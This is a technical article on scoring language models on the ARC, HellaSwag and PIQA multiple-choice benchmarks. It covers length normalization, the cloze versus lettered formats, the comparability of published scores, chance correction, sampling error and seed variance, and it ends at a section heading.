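| Rule | Formula | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | LL(option \| prompt) | −20 | −40 | A |
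| Per token | LL(option \| prompt) / tokens | −2.0 | −2.5 | A |
| Per byte | LL(option \| prompt) / bytes | −0.50 | −0.40 | B |
| Minus unconditional | LL(option \| prompt) − LL(option) | 2 | 10 | B |

The total has the clearest meaning because it is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the option if it continued the prompt by sampling from its own probabilities. Option A has a much higher total, partly because it is shorter.

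The second and third rules use averages. Option B scores worse than option A per token but better per byte because its tokens are longer, averaging 6.25 bytes compared with 4. Long tokens tend to be common words that the tokenizer keeps whole.

The fourth rule subtracts the option's log-likelihood on its own, called the unconditional log-likelihood, from its log-likelihood after the prompt. The difference is 2 for option A, which means the prompt makes it about 7 times as probable, and 10 for option B, which means the prompt makes it about 22,000 times as probable. This rule doesn't penalize an option for being long or unusual, because length and rare words lower both log-likelihoods.

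The harness reports the first rule as acc. Its other standard score, acc_norm, divides by the length of the option's text. If option B is correct, this item counts as wrong under acc and right under acc_norm.

EleutherAI does not report the per-token score because it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second model assigns the same log-likelihoods to the two options but splits option B into 25 tokens instead of 16. Its average for B is then −1.6 instead of −2.5, which changes the answer from A to B even though both options are as probable as before. This problem would be especially serious in studies such as that of Lee and colleagues, who compared models with different tokenizers.

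OpenAI scored most of GPT-3's multiple-choice tests per token, but it used the fourth rule for ARC and two other tests. EleutherAI points out that the only reason OpenAI gave for this exception was that it improved the results. The harness offers the fourth rule as acc_mutual_info, but the LM Evaluation Harness guide *Scoring & Metrics* explains that only acc and acc_norm are applied by default. The fourth rule also needs an extra pass for every option, which doubles the passes for HellaSwag to more than 80,000.

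### Characters or bytes

On the LM Evaluation Harness page *Metrics*, the function for acc_norm divides the log-likelihood by the number of characters, and a separate function, acc_bytes, divides it by the number of bytes. The code in version 0.4 also counts characters for acc_norm. EleutherAI's overview gives a slightly different definition of acc_norm, the log-likelihood divided by the number of bytes, and many papers repeat it.

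The difference between counting bytes and counting characters hardly matters for these three tests. Unaccented letters, digits and simple punctuation take one byte each, so most English options have as many bytes as characters. The two counts differ when an option contains "é" or a degree sign, which take two bytes, or a curly apostrophe, which takes three. In a language whose characters all take three bytes, every option's score would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same.

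When the version 0.4 code measures an option's length, it also leaves out the space between the prompt and the option, although the model has to predict that space along with the first word. This affects short options a little more than long ones. For example, the code counts "mass" as 4 characters instead of 5.

### When one answer has several wordings

A model can also miss an item because it would have phrased the right answer differently. Holtzman and colleagues (2021) called this problem surface form competition. *Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with "dog" and "puppy". If both would answer a question, the model divides its probability between them. The test usually lists only one, which gets less probability than it would if it were the only way to express the answer.

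In the mineral example, "luster" has a log-likelihood of −7.0, or a probability of about 0.0009, while "hardness" has a probability of about 0.011. The model might also give "lustre", "shine" and "how shiny it is" a combined probability of 0.015. The right idea would then have a total probability of about 0.016, higher than that of "hardness". But the harness scores only the listed wording, so it counts "hardness" as the model's answer.

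Dividing each log-likelihood by the answer's length in characters still leaves the longer, wrong answer ahead, with "hardness" at −0.56 and "luster" at −1.17. Subtracting the unconditional log-likelihood might help. If the model gives "luster" −14 and "hardness" −10 without a prompt, the question raises "luster" by 7.0 and "hardness" by only 5.5, so "luster" scores higher. The subtraction corrects for "luster" being a rare word with or without the question.

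Bayes' rule shows what this score measures:

log P(option | question) − log P(option) = log P(question | option) − log P(question)

The last term is the same for every option, so the rule picks the option that would make the question most probable, if the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Both sides also equal the pointwise mutual information of question and option, which ARC's word-association filter computed for pairs of words and phrases. A small model that relies on similar associations may therefore do badly on ARC-Challenge under this rule too.

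The unconditional log-likelihood is hard to measure well. Without a prompt, the model treats "luster" as the beginning of a document, and few documents begin with an exam answer. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the baseline after a short neutral phrase that suits the task, such as one announcing an answer.

It is less clear how often competition between wordings makes a model miss the right answer. Under the total rule, this can happen only if the combined probability of all the unlisted texts is larger than the gap between the top two options. For example, it cannot happen if the gap is 0.5 and the unlisted texts have a combined probability of 0.3. This check is possible for one-word answers but is not useful for HellaSwag, where any particular sentence has a tiny probability and almost all the probability lies outside the four endings.

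Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation more directly in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. If competition lowers a model's accuracy, accuracy should rise when the model puts more of its probability on the listed wordings. They increased that probability by listing the options in the prompt and showing the model solved examples. Accuracy did not improve for some models, and for some it fell. Competition may still affect individual items, but moving probability onto the listed options does not guarantee better answers.

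An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that removing the competition between wordings isn't enough on these three tests. They trained two models with 2 billion parameters each on the same 350 billion tokens of educational web text, one in the normal direction and the other backwards. The backward model scored each option by the probability of the question given that option. It always scored the same question text, so different wordings no longer competed. The normal model used a length-corrected log-likelihood.

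| Test | Normal model | Backward model |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 74.5 | 57.1 |
| HellaSwag | 60.6 | 42.2 |
| ARC (Easy and Challenge combined) | 60.7 | 52.3 |
| OpenbookQA | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The backward model did better on 4 of the 11 tests in the study, including the last two in the table, but much worse on PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison changes two things at once, because the backward model also learned to predict text in an unusual direction and was slightly worse at it. HellaSwag tests the prediction of what happens next, which is what a normal model is trained to do. The result is therefore only weak evidence about competition, but it gives no reason to think competition is the main obstacle on these tests.

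### Why dividing by length can go too far

A scoring rule has a length bias if it favours short or long options for reasons unrelated to their content. An option's total log-probability favours short options. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that dividing the total by the option's length often over-corrects and favours long options instead.

Zhang and colleagues mention one way this can happen. In "Hong Kong", the second word is almost certain to follow the first. Suppose the two words have log-probabilities of −5.0 and −0.1, and the competing option "Tokyo" is a single token with −4.0. The total favours "Tokyo", −4.0 against −5.1. But "Kong" adds five characters, including the space, and lowers the total by only 0.1, so the ease of completing the name gives "Hong Kong" the better score per character, −0.57 against −0.80.

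The same thing happens in ordinary sentences if their first words are harder to predict than the rest. After "Answer:", a great many words could come next, while the end of a long phrase follows more or less from its beginning. Suppose that the first token of a typical option has a log-probability of −6 and every later token has −2. An option with 2 tokens then gets −8 and an option with 10 tokens gets −24. Neither is better than one would expect for its length, so a fair rule should treat them as equal. The three possible corrections give:

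| Rule | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −8 | −24 | Short option |
| Per token | −4.0 | −2.4 | Long option |
| Total plus 2 for each token | −4 | −4 | None |

The average favours the long option because it spreads the first token's low log-probability over more tokens. The last rule works here because it adds back exactly the amount by which each later token lowers the total. Real options are less regular, and the right amount to add will differ between models and tests.

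Oostermeijer proposed a scoring rule called Bayesian accuracy that makes the assumption about length explicit. It starts with a prior, which is a statement of how probable answers of different lengths are before one looks at their content. It then combines this prior with the model's probabilities to get a posterior probability for each option, and the option with the highest posterior is the model's answer. In Bayesian calculations a prior multiplies a probability, so on a logarithmic scale it adds a term. In its simplest form, a score of this type is:

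score(option) = LL(option | prompt) + log prior(length of option)

A prior that rises by a constant factor with each token adds a constant to the log-probability per token, like the 2 in the table. This can cancel any effect that grows in proportion to length, which dividing by length cannot do when the first token is harder to predict than the rest.

Across several benchmarks and numbers of examples in the prompt, Bayesian accuracy had consistently lower length bias than both the total and the length-normalised score. It needs no additional passes because it reuses the log-likelihoods the harness already has. But reducing length bias doesn't always raise the score. If the right answers in a dataset happen to be longer than the distractors, a rule that favours long options will raise the score without any improvement in the model. Removing the bias would then lower the score and make it more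 informative.

The effect of using total or per-character scores depends on the lengths of the options. If all of an item's options have the same length, both methods always give the same answer. The harness can save its results item by item, so a researcher can check whether a model picks the longest option more often than that option is correct.

### Which score people report

Acc_norm is the usual choice for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran on the harness, helped establish this custom. When paopao0226 asked about the ARC score in *acc or acc_norm?*, another user replied with the leaderboard's code, which used acc_norm for both tests. The leaderboard did not include PIQA, and papers report either acc or acc_norm for it.

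On HellaSwag, whose endings can differ considerably in length, the choice makes a large difference. The harness gives these scores for the smallest and the largest version of GPT-2:

| Model | Parameters | acc | acc_norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 40.0 | 50.9 |

For GPT-2 XL, acc_norm is almost 11 points higher than acc. Both columns use the same model and log-likelihoods, but dividing by length changes the outcome of at least a thousand of the 10,042 items. The gap between the two models also changes, from 11 points under acc to 20 under acc_norm. A four-point gap between two models under one rule could therefore be considerably larger or smaller under the other, and readers can't tell which if a paper reports only one score.

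Two scores with the same name can come from different procedures. Another scoring script for HellaSwag uses the raw text, with no topic label or clean-up, and its version of acc_norm divides by the number of tokens. On that metric, GPT-2 XL gets 48.9% with this script and 50.9% with the harness. Both calculate acc from the total log-likelihood, but the script gives 38.4% and the harness 40.0%. This 1.6-point difference must come mainly from the prompt, and it is almost half the size of a four-point gap between two models.

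The two published ARC-Challenge scores for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model differ by six points. This gives a rough idea of how much the scoring rule matters, although different groups ran the tests, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Depending on the rule, a very small model can appear to score clearly below chance or about level with it.

PIQA depends much less on the rule because its two solutions are usually almost the same length. In the outdoor pillow item, the words before "tin can" and "trash bag" have the same log-probabilities in both solutions because the model reads from left to right, so they cancel out. The choice depends on how probable each object is at that point and how probable the rest of the solution is after it. "Trash bag" is only two letters longer than "tin can", so acc and acc_norm will disagree only if the two totals are very close.

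## Whether the model sees the other options

The harness's scoring rules all score each option without showing the model the others, which is unfair for some questions. For example, "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse. A model given only the question and "puppy" can't determine whether the answer is right.

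### One question in two formats

The harness uses the cloze format for the ARC question about minerals. The prompt consists of the question and "Answer:", and the harness scores "luster", "mass", "weight" and "hardness" one at a time.

In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options, and the program scores only the letters:

score(option) = log P(letter of the option | question and all options)

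For the same question, the lettered prompt has this layout, with a placeholder for the question's wording:

```
Question: [the question about minerals]
 A. luster
 B. mass
 C. weight
 D. hardness
Answer:
```

The program then compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Suppose the model gives them 0.30, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.25. It gets the item right because A, the correct answer, has the highest probability. The program ignores the remaining 0.23, which is on other tokens. Each letter is one token, so the score needs no length correction. It also no longer matters that "luster" is a rare word, or that the model might have given "shine" a higher probability.

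*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, puts a space before each letter in the list so that the letter is the same token there as it is after "Answer:".

### The case for showing the options

The puppy example comes from Borchmann's *In Case You Missed It* (2024), a short paper republished the next year as *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (2025). Borchmann estimated that 31% of ARC-Challenge questions and 21% of ARC-Easy questions are hard to answer without seeing the other options. These figures are rough because OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the questions after being given a few examples of each kind. Some questions are also hard to classify, such as an ARC-Challenge item that asks which skin surface gives the most heat when someone rubs their hands together. The question asks for a comparison, but "dry palms" is a sensible answer even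 without seeing the wet, oily and lotion-covered options.

The format makes a big difference to large models' scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93% in the lettered format. Its score on ARC-Easy rose less, from 84% to 98%, so the gap between the two sets shrank from 20 points to 5. Borchmann concluded that the Challenge Set had looked so much harder than ARC-Easy mainly because of how people ran the test.

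Comparative questions probably don't account for the whole rise. If Llama had guessed on that 31% of the items in the cloze format and got every one right in the lettered format, its score would have gone up by about 23 points, not 29. Rare wordings and differences in length are likely reasons for the rest.

There are other arguments for having the model answer with a letter. Pupils see all the options when they take the exam. Gu and colleagues note that an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense by itself. And a chat service that returns only text can still answer with a letter, so researchers can compare it with models whose probabilities they can read.

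Borchmann recommends the lettered format for nearly all multiple-choice tests, including PIQA, but makes an exception for HellaSwag because it asks for the continuation of a text. Borchmann concedes that the format may let the order of the options sway a model and make patterns among them easier to exploit.

### Small models and letters

The smallest model in Borchmann's main comparison had 8 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, some of them much smaller, in both formats with five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows some of their scores in per cent.

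| Base model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, lettered | HellaSwag, cloze | HellaSwag, lettered | PIQA, cloze | PIQA, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 69 | 52 |
| OLMo-1B | 39 | 25 | 65 | 25 | 74 | 51 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 38 | 26 | 61 | 26 | 72 | 50 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 47 | 51 | 70 | 52 | 76 | 63 |
| Falcon-7B | 50 | 27 | 79 | 28 | 79 | 51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56 | 67 | 84 | 62 | 80 | 74 |
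| Llama 3 70B | 69 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 83 | 92 |

Eight of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge in the lettered format, which is close to chance. In the cloze format, the same eight scored between 31% and 50%. Judging by the lettered format alone, Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B would seem equally bad at science.

On ARC-Easy, Falcon-7B got 81% in the cloze format and 25% with letters, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low lettered scores. To answer with a letter, a model has to pick the option that fits, link it to its letter and give that letter a high probability. A model that can't make the link may choose the same letter for every question, which scores about 25% because the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters.

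OLMES deals with this by running both formats and reporting the higher score. It also fixes the wording of the prompt, the five examples and the length correction for each test. Taking the higher score gives both weak and strong models a usable result, but scores from different formats may not measure quite the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2-0.5B has an OLMES score of 48.4% from the lettered format and Llama 3.2 1B has 43.5% from the cloze format, so some of Qwen2-0.5B's five-point lead may come from skill at answering with letters.

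### When the lettered format starts to work

Gu and colleagues followed one model with 7 billion parameters, the April 2024 version of OLMo, through its training. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the model's lettered score stayed at chance level until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. The lettered score then rose past the cloze score, which levelled off.

The earlier OLMo model of the same size scored 27% on ARC-Challenge when answering with letters, against 67% for the April 2024 version. In the cloze format, the two models scored 46% and 51%. The 40-point difference with letters therefore probably comes mostly from skill with the format, and only a small part from better knowledge of science.

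For models of around 1 billion parameters, the threshold seems to come later. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reports that models below about 1.5 to 2 billion often struggle to answer by letter, though longer training helps. The paper compares base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with their instruction-trained versions on lettered MMLU. The instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B did much better than the base versions. Models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens showed little or no gap between the two versions, so they had already learned the format as base models.

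Gamayun was trained on only 2.6 trillion tokens. Its developers then taught it the multiple-choice format, using questions that a larger model had generated from web pages. Practice with exam questions can therefore raise a model's score when it answers by letter.

Many developers still avoid lettered answer choices when testing models this small. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC Early Stage Evaluation for LLM Training Competition* reports that lettered MMLU gives essentially random results for most models below 1 billion parameters, while HellaSwag separates models early in training. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) leaves two lettered exams out of its main results because every 1-billion-parameter model scored at chance on them.

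But some recent small models handle letters well. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models in both formats. These are the zero-shot scores of three small base models, in per cent:

| Base model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, lettered | HellaSwag, cloze | HellaSwag, lettered | PIQA, cloze | PIQA, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 34 | 63 | 51 | 30 | 71 | 60 |
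| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 44 | 63 | 25 | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40 | 80 | 63 | 29 | 75 | 57 |

On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.2 1B is about 2 points ahead of Qwen3 0.6B in the cloze format and more than 18 points behind it in the lettered format. Both results are called ARC-Challenge scores, but a developer who picked the higher-scoring model would pick a different one under each format.

The cloze prompts probably exaggerate the gap between formats on ARC-Challenge somewhat. They contained only the question, without the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", so it was less clear that an answer should follow. With five solved examples, Qwen3 1.7B's cloze score rose from 40% to 54%, still far below its lettered score.

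Examples made an even larger difference to HellaSwag in the lettered format. One example raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 29% to 62%, nearly level with its cloze score. On PIQA, one example raised the model's lettered score from 57% to 78%, slightly above its cloze score. The model could evidently use letters, but the prompt without examples had not made the task clear. Llama 3.2 1B stayed near 25% on HellaSwag even with ten examples, and on ARC-Challenge one example lowered its lettered score from 44% to 35%.

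Lee, Jung and colleagues argue that even within a single test, some items suit one format and some suit the other. They trained a classifier to choose the format for each item, which raised Llama 3.2 1B's PIQA score from 76.7% to 88.4%. They think gains like this show that using one format for every item understates a model's ability.

The classifier's input includes the position of the right answer, which may explain the reported score. Suppose Llama almost always picks the same letter on PIQA, which would fit its lettered score of 49%. The classifier could then choose the lettered format only for the items where that letter is correct. This would correct about half of the 23.3% of items that Llama gets wrong in the cloze format, for a total of about 88.3%. The reported score is so close to this that it is poor evidence of hidden ability.

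### Published scores for the same model

Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for several models. For Llama 2 13B, they found scores in the papers that introduced Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Falcon, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in Meta's model card for Llama 3. They added their own OLMES result.

| Where the score appeared | Solved examples | Format | Length correction | Score (%) |
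|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Unclear, probably cloze | Unknown | 48.8 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | Per character | 49.4 |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | Probably per character | 49.4 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | Per character | 59.4 |
| OLMES | 5 | Lettered | None | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Lettered | None | 67.6 |

The same model scores from 48.8% to 67.6%, and format explains less than half of that range. In the cloze format, its score is 10 points higher with 25 examples than with none. Changing to letters adds another 8.

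The leaderboard and the model card both label the test ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, but Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard and by 11 points on the model card.

A change of format between two generations of a model can also look like progress. Technical reports seldom state the format, so Borchmann reran the tests both ways and checked which result was closer to the published one. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a rise of more than 35 points. Judging by the reruns, the first figure came from the cloze format and the second from the lettered one. The newer model scored about 7 points higher than the older one when both used the cloze format, and about 12 points higher when both used the lettered format.

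An early version of EleutherAI's harness combined the two approaches when it ran MMLU, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The prompt listed the options with letters, but the program scored each letter together with the full text of the answer. LLaMA 65B got 49% this way and 64% when only the letters were scored. Falcon 40B got 53% and 56%, so it was ahead of LLaMA with the first method and behind with the second.

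### What to check before comparing two scores

Two published scores are comparable only if the following details match:

- **The format:** cloze, lettered or a hybrid. For OLMES scores, this means checking which of the two formats produced the higher result.
- **The solved examples:** how many the prompt contains and, ideally, which ones.
- **The length correction**, if the format is cloze.
- **The prompt:** its exact wording, including any labels or instructions. Small changes matter less than the format does. When Gu and colleagues reworded their PIQA prompt slightly and replaced three of the five examples, the scores of five models moved by at most 1.6 points.
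- **The items:** OLMES uses a sample of 1,000 HellaSwag questions, while the harness uses the whole validation set.
- **The model:** whether it is the base model or a version trained to follow instructions.

If a paper leaves these details out, rerunning the test may not recover them. Google reported 71.4% on ARC-Challenge for Gemma 2 27B. Borchmann measured 65.8% in the cloze format and 90.0% in the lettered format, and classified Google's score as cloze. That is probably right, but the format doesn't explain the remaining difference of almost 6 points.

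## Chance level, sampling error and the size of a real difference

Even when two scores come from exactly the same set-up, the raw percentages can mislead. Chance level differs between the tests, so one can't directly compare a model's 70% on PIQA, 45% on HellaSwag and 30% on ARC-Challenge. A simple correction puts them on one scale:

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

The correction for guessing is (s − b) / (1 − b), where s is the score and b is the chance level, both written as fractions. It assumes that a test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, so the expected score is k + (1 − k)b. Setting this equal to s and solving for k gives the formula. A score at chance level becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. The PIQA score becomes (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40, the HellaSwag score 0.27 and the ARC-Challenge score 0.07.

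A chance-corrected score of 0.40 on PIQA doesn't mean that the model knows 40% of the answers, because language models don't guess at random. Scores below chance become negative, as with the 21.8% on ARC-Challenge in *CART*, which becomes −0.04.

### How much depends on the choice of items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar items. The measured score is then an estimate of the score on the whole collection, so it has a sampling error even though rerunning the harness on the same model gives essentially the same score.

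Suppose a model would get a fraction p of that collection right. Each item drawn scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Because p is unknown, the measured score replaces it in the standard error formula. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of that score will contain p in about 95% of draws.

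| Test | Score (%) | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 70 | 1,838 | 1.1 | 67.9 to 72.1 |
| HellaSwag | 45 | 10,042 | 0.5 | 44.0 to 46.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 30 | 1,172 | 1.3 | 27.4 to 32.6 |

The ARC-Challenge score is above chance, but its corrected value could be anywhere between about 0.03 and 0.10.

The formula assumes that items are independent. If several HellaSwag items come from the same video or article, a model may tend to get them all right or all wrong, and the true error is then larger than the formula gives. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage.

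### Why a plain average misleads

Many papers average the raw percentages. For the model above, the average is 48.3%, while guessing would average 33.3%. A 6-point gain on either PIQA or HellaSwag raises this average by 2 points, but on the corrected scale the gain is 0.12 for PIQA and only 0.08 for HellaSwag.

Correcting for chance doesn't solve every problem with averaging. Small models differ much more on HellaSwag than on PIQA, so HellaSwag largely determines which model ranks first, with or without the correction. Averaging can also give items unequal weight. *on'ona* (2026), which compares designs for small models, weights eight tests equally in its average, so one ARC-Challenge item counts as much as 8.6 HellaSwag items. In a plain average of the three scores above, ARC-Challenge contributes more than half of the sampling variance, though it is the least informative of the three for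 a model this close to chance.

### Two models at 30% and 32%

Suppose model A gets 352 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge items right (30%) and model B gets 375 (32%). If each model had answered its own separate draw of items, the two errors would be independent and their variances would add up:

√(1.34² + 1.36²) = 1.91 points

The gap is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +5.7 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time.

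But A and B answered the same items, so one can compare them item by item. The counts might look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 238 | 114 |
| **A wrong** | 137 | 683 |

Only the 251 items that exactly one model got right affect the gap. B won 137 of them and A won 114. If r is the share of such items and g is the gap, the standard error of the paired comparison is:

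√((r − g²) / n) = √((0.214 − 0.0004) / 1,172) = 1.35 points

Pairing narrows the error because the same items tend to be easy for different models. A sample with many easy items raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. With pairing, the interval is −0.7 to +4.6 points, which still includes zero. A gap of 23 items would exclude zero only if the models differed on fewer than about 138 items.

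The byte-based and token-based models that tied on HellaSwag agreed this closely, differing on 1,342 of 10,042 items. That gives a paired standard error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.64 if one ignores the pairing. Readers need the results for each item to calculate the paired error, since the two published percentages aren't enough.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a given gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gap above, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test would need:

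n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r − g²) / g² ≈ 4,200 items

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 items, so with the same amount of disagreement between models, the gap would have to be about 3.8 points to stand out from sampling error. HellaSwag is large enough for most comparisons. A gap between 62% and 58% there is almost six standard errors, even without pairing the two models' answers by item, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain it.

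### What the harness's error leaves out

The LM Evaluation Harness prints a standard error beside each score, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, which is practically the formula above. The calculation uses a single model and a single prompt, so it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of items. It leaves out variation from the training seed, the wording of the prompt, the choice of solved examples and the training checkpoint.

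The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their starting values. The standard deviation between the runs, averaged over training, was 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.41 on PIQA and 0.21 on HellaSwag. These are smaller than the sampling errors, which were about 1.4, 1.0 and 0.5 points.

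The seed still matters despite the smaller numbers, because the two kinds of error affect different claims. Sampling error limits how sure we can be that this particular model would stay ahead on new items, while the spread between seeds limits how sure we can be that a training recipe would win again if both recipes were rerun. With a spread of 0.80 points between seeds, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge about one time in twenty.

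*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the fine-tuning seed moved scores on a 1,000-item test about twice as much as sampling error would suggest.

The best evidence on how much small models' scores vary between training runs comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On tests where the models did better than chance, runs of the same size usually reached similar scores. But two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs became unstable during training and ended with unusually low scores. If a team trains only one baseline and gets a run like that, it could wrongly credit its new method with the difference.

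Runs with similar scores also answered many questions differently. On ARC-Easy, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the four options were chosen equally often, two runs would have picked the same one on only about 62% of the questions.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) used eight of the 410-million-parameter runs to measure how much the probability of the right answer changed from seed to seed. Items from HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were over-represented among the least stable. Haupt and colleagues suggest that wrong answers made to fool weak models often have almost the same probability as the right answer, so a small shift reverses the model's choice. HellaSwag's total score can still be stable, as it was in Madaan and colleagues' runs,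 because thousands of these reversals largely cancel out.

Few papers include enough runs to measure how much scores vary between seeds. *on'ona* reports its main results from one seed each and states that its few repeated runs are "not uncertainty estimates" for them.

Scores also vary with the prompt. When Gu and colleagues made small changes to the wording and examples of their PIQA prompt, scores moved by up to 1.6 points, more than the test's standard error.

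### The best of several set-ups

When researchers try several prompts and report the best score, that score is partly luck. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes that, to be fair, the best score from t prompts should be compared with the best score from t random guessers.

Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right. The best of t guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. The expected best score is therefore:

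(1 / n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

The sum runs over every possible number of right answers. For the three tests, a close approximation gives these baselines, in per cent:

| Test | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50.0 | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 25.7 | 26.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

A score of 28% on ARC-Challenge is fairly good evidence that a model isn't guessing if it came from one planned test, since guessing scores that high only about 1% of the time. If 28% was the best of ten attempts, the chance of getting it by guessing rises to about 10%.

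Yauney and Mimno tested six compressed models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks with at most 200 items each. They chose the best of up to 200 sets of solved examples. Of the 255 best scores that beat ordinary chance, 56 did not beat the stronger baseline. The problem is smaller on tests with more items, as the HellaSwag row shows. The baseline assumes that the guessers are independent, but a model gives many of the same answers under two similar prompts.

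Picking the best-scoring prompt can distort comparisons between good models too. If a model's scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten independent attempts will be about 1.5 points above its average. A team that tunes the prompt for its own model but uses a standard prompt for the rival gives its own model that advantage. It could avoid this by choosing the prompt on the training items, which zero-shot tests of base models don't otherwise use, and then running the usual test once.

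### Two recent claims

Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026), in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, replaced a standard part of a small language model with a learned memory. They compared their model, which has 82 million parameters, with an ordinary one of 103 million. Their model did slightly worse on most tests but scored higher on WinoGrande (51.5% against 50.5%), which tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. They suggested that the memory might be particularly suited to this task, but called the result preliminary.

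The gain on WinoGrande is well within sampling error. It amounts to 12 of the validation set's 1,267 items, or about 1 point, and its unpaired standard error is about 2 points. In a paired test, the gain could be statistically significant only if the two models gave different answers on fewer than 38 items. Neither score is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Zanarini and colleagues also concluded that completing passages depends less on the part they had replaced, because their model lost 0.3 points on HellaSwag and 1.7 on PIQA. But the ordinary model scored only 26.9% on HellaSwag, less than two points above chance. As a share of the ordinary model's margin above chance, the losses are similar, at about 15% on HellaSwag and 18% on PIQA. Both losses are also within the unpaired error.

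The gain that Liu and colleagues report from their added training term is more convincing, at least when compared with the variation between seeds. They continued training GPT-2 with and without the term, using three seeds for each. The average score over ten tests rose from 34.95% to 35.61%, while the standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.1 points. Three other models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, also improved on average. This is good evidence that the method raises the average on those items. It is weak evidence of a gain on PIQA or ARC-Challenge separately, since GPT-2 gained only 0.2 and 0.6 points on them, and Qwen3-0.6B lost 2.5 points on PIQA.

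Their larger gain on PIQA, from 64.5% to 68.5% when they trained a model from scratch, is weaker evidence and compares only two runs. Eight of the ten scores reported for each run are whole or half percentages, which suggests that each of those eight tests used only about 200 items. If so, the gain is eight questions, with an unpaired standard error of 4.7 points. On all 1,838 items, a four-point gain would be about 2.6 standard errors.

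## How much of the score comes from the wording of the answers

The gap between two models' scores can be far too large to be sampling error and still have little to do with common sense. A model that is better at telling natural English from clumsy English will score higher on HellaSwag, including on new items of the same kind. Researchers check for this with an answer-only test, where they remove the context or replace it with filler and measure how much of the score remains. Without the context, models of about 1 billion parameters usually keep more than half of their margin above chance on HellaSwag and about three-quarters of it on PIQA.

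### Four ways to get an item right

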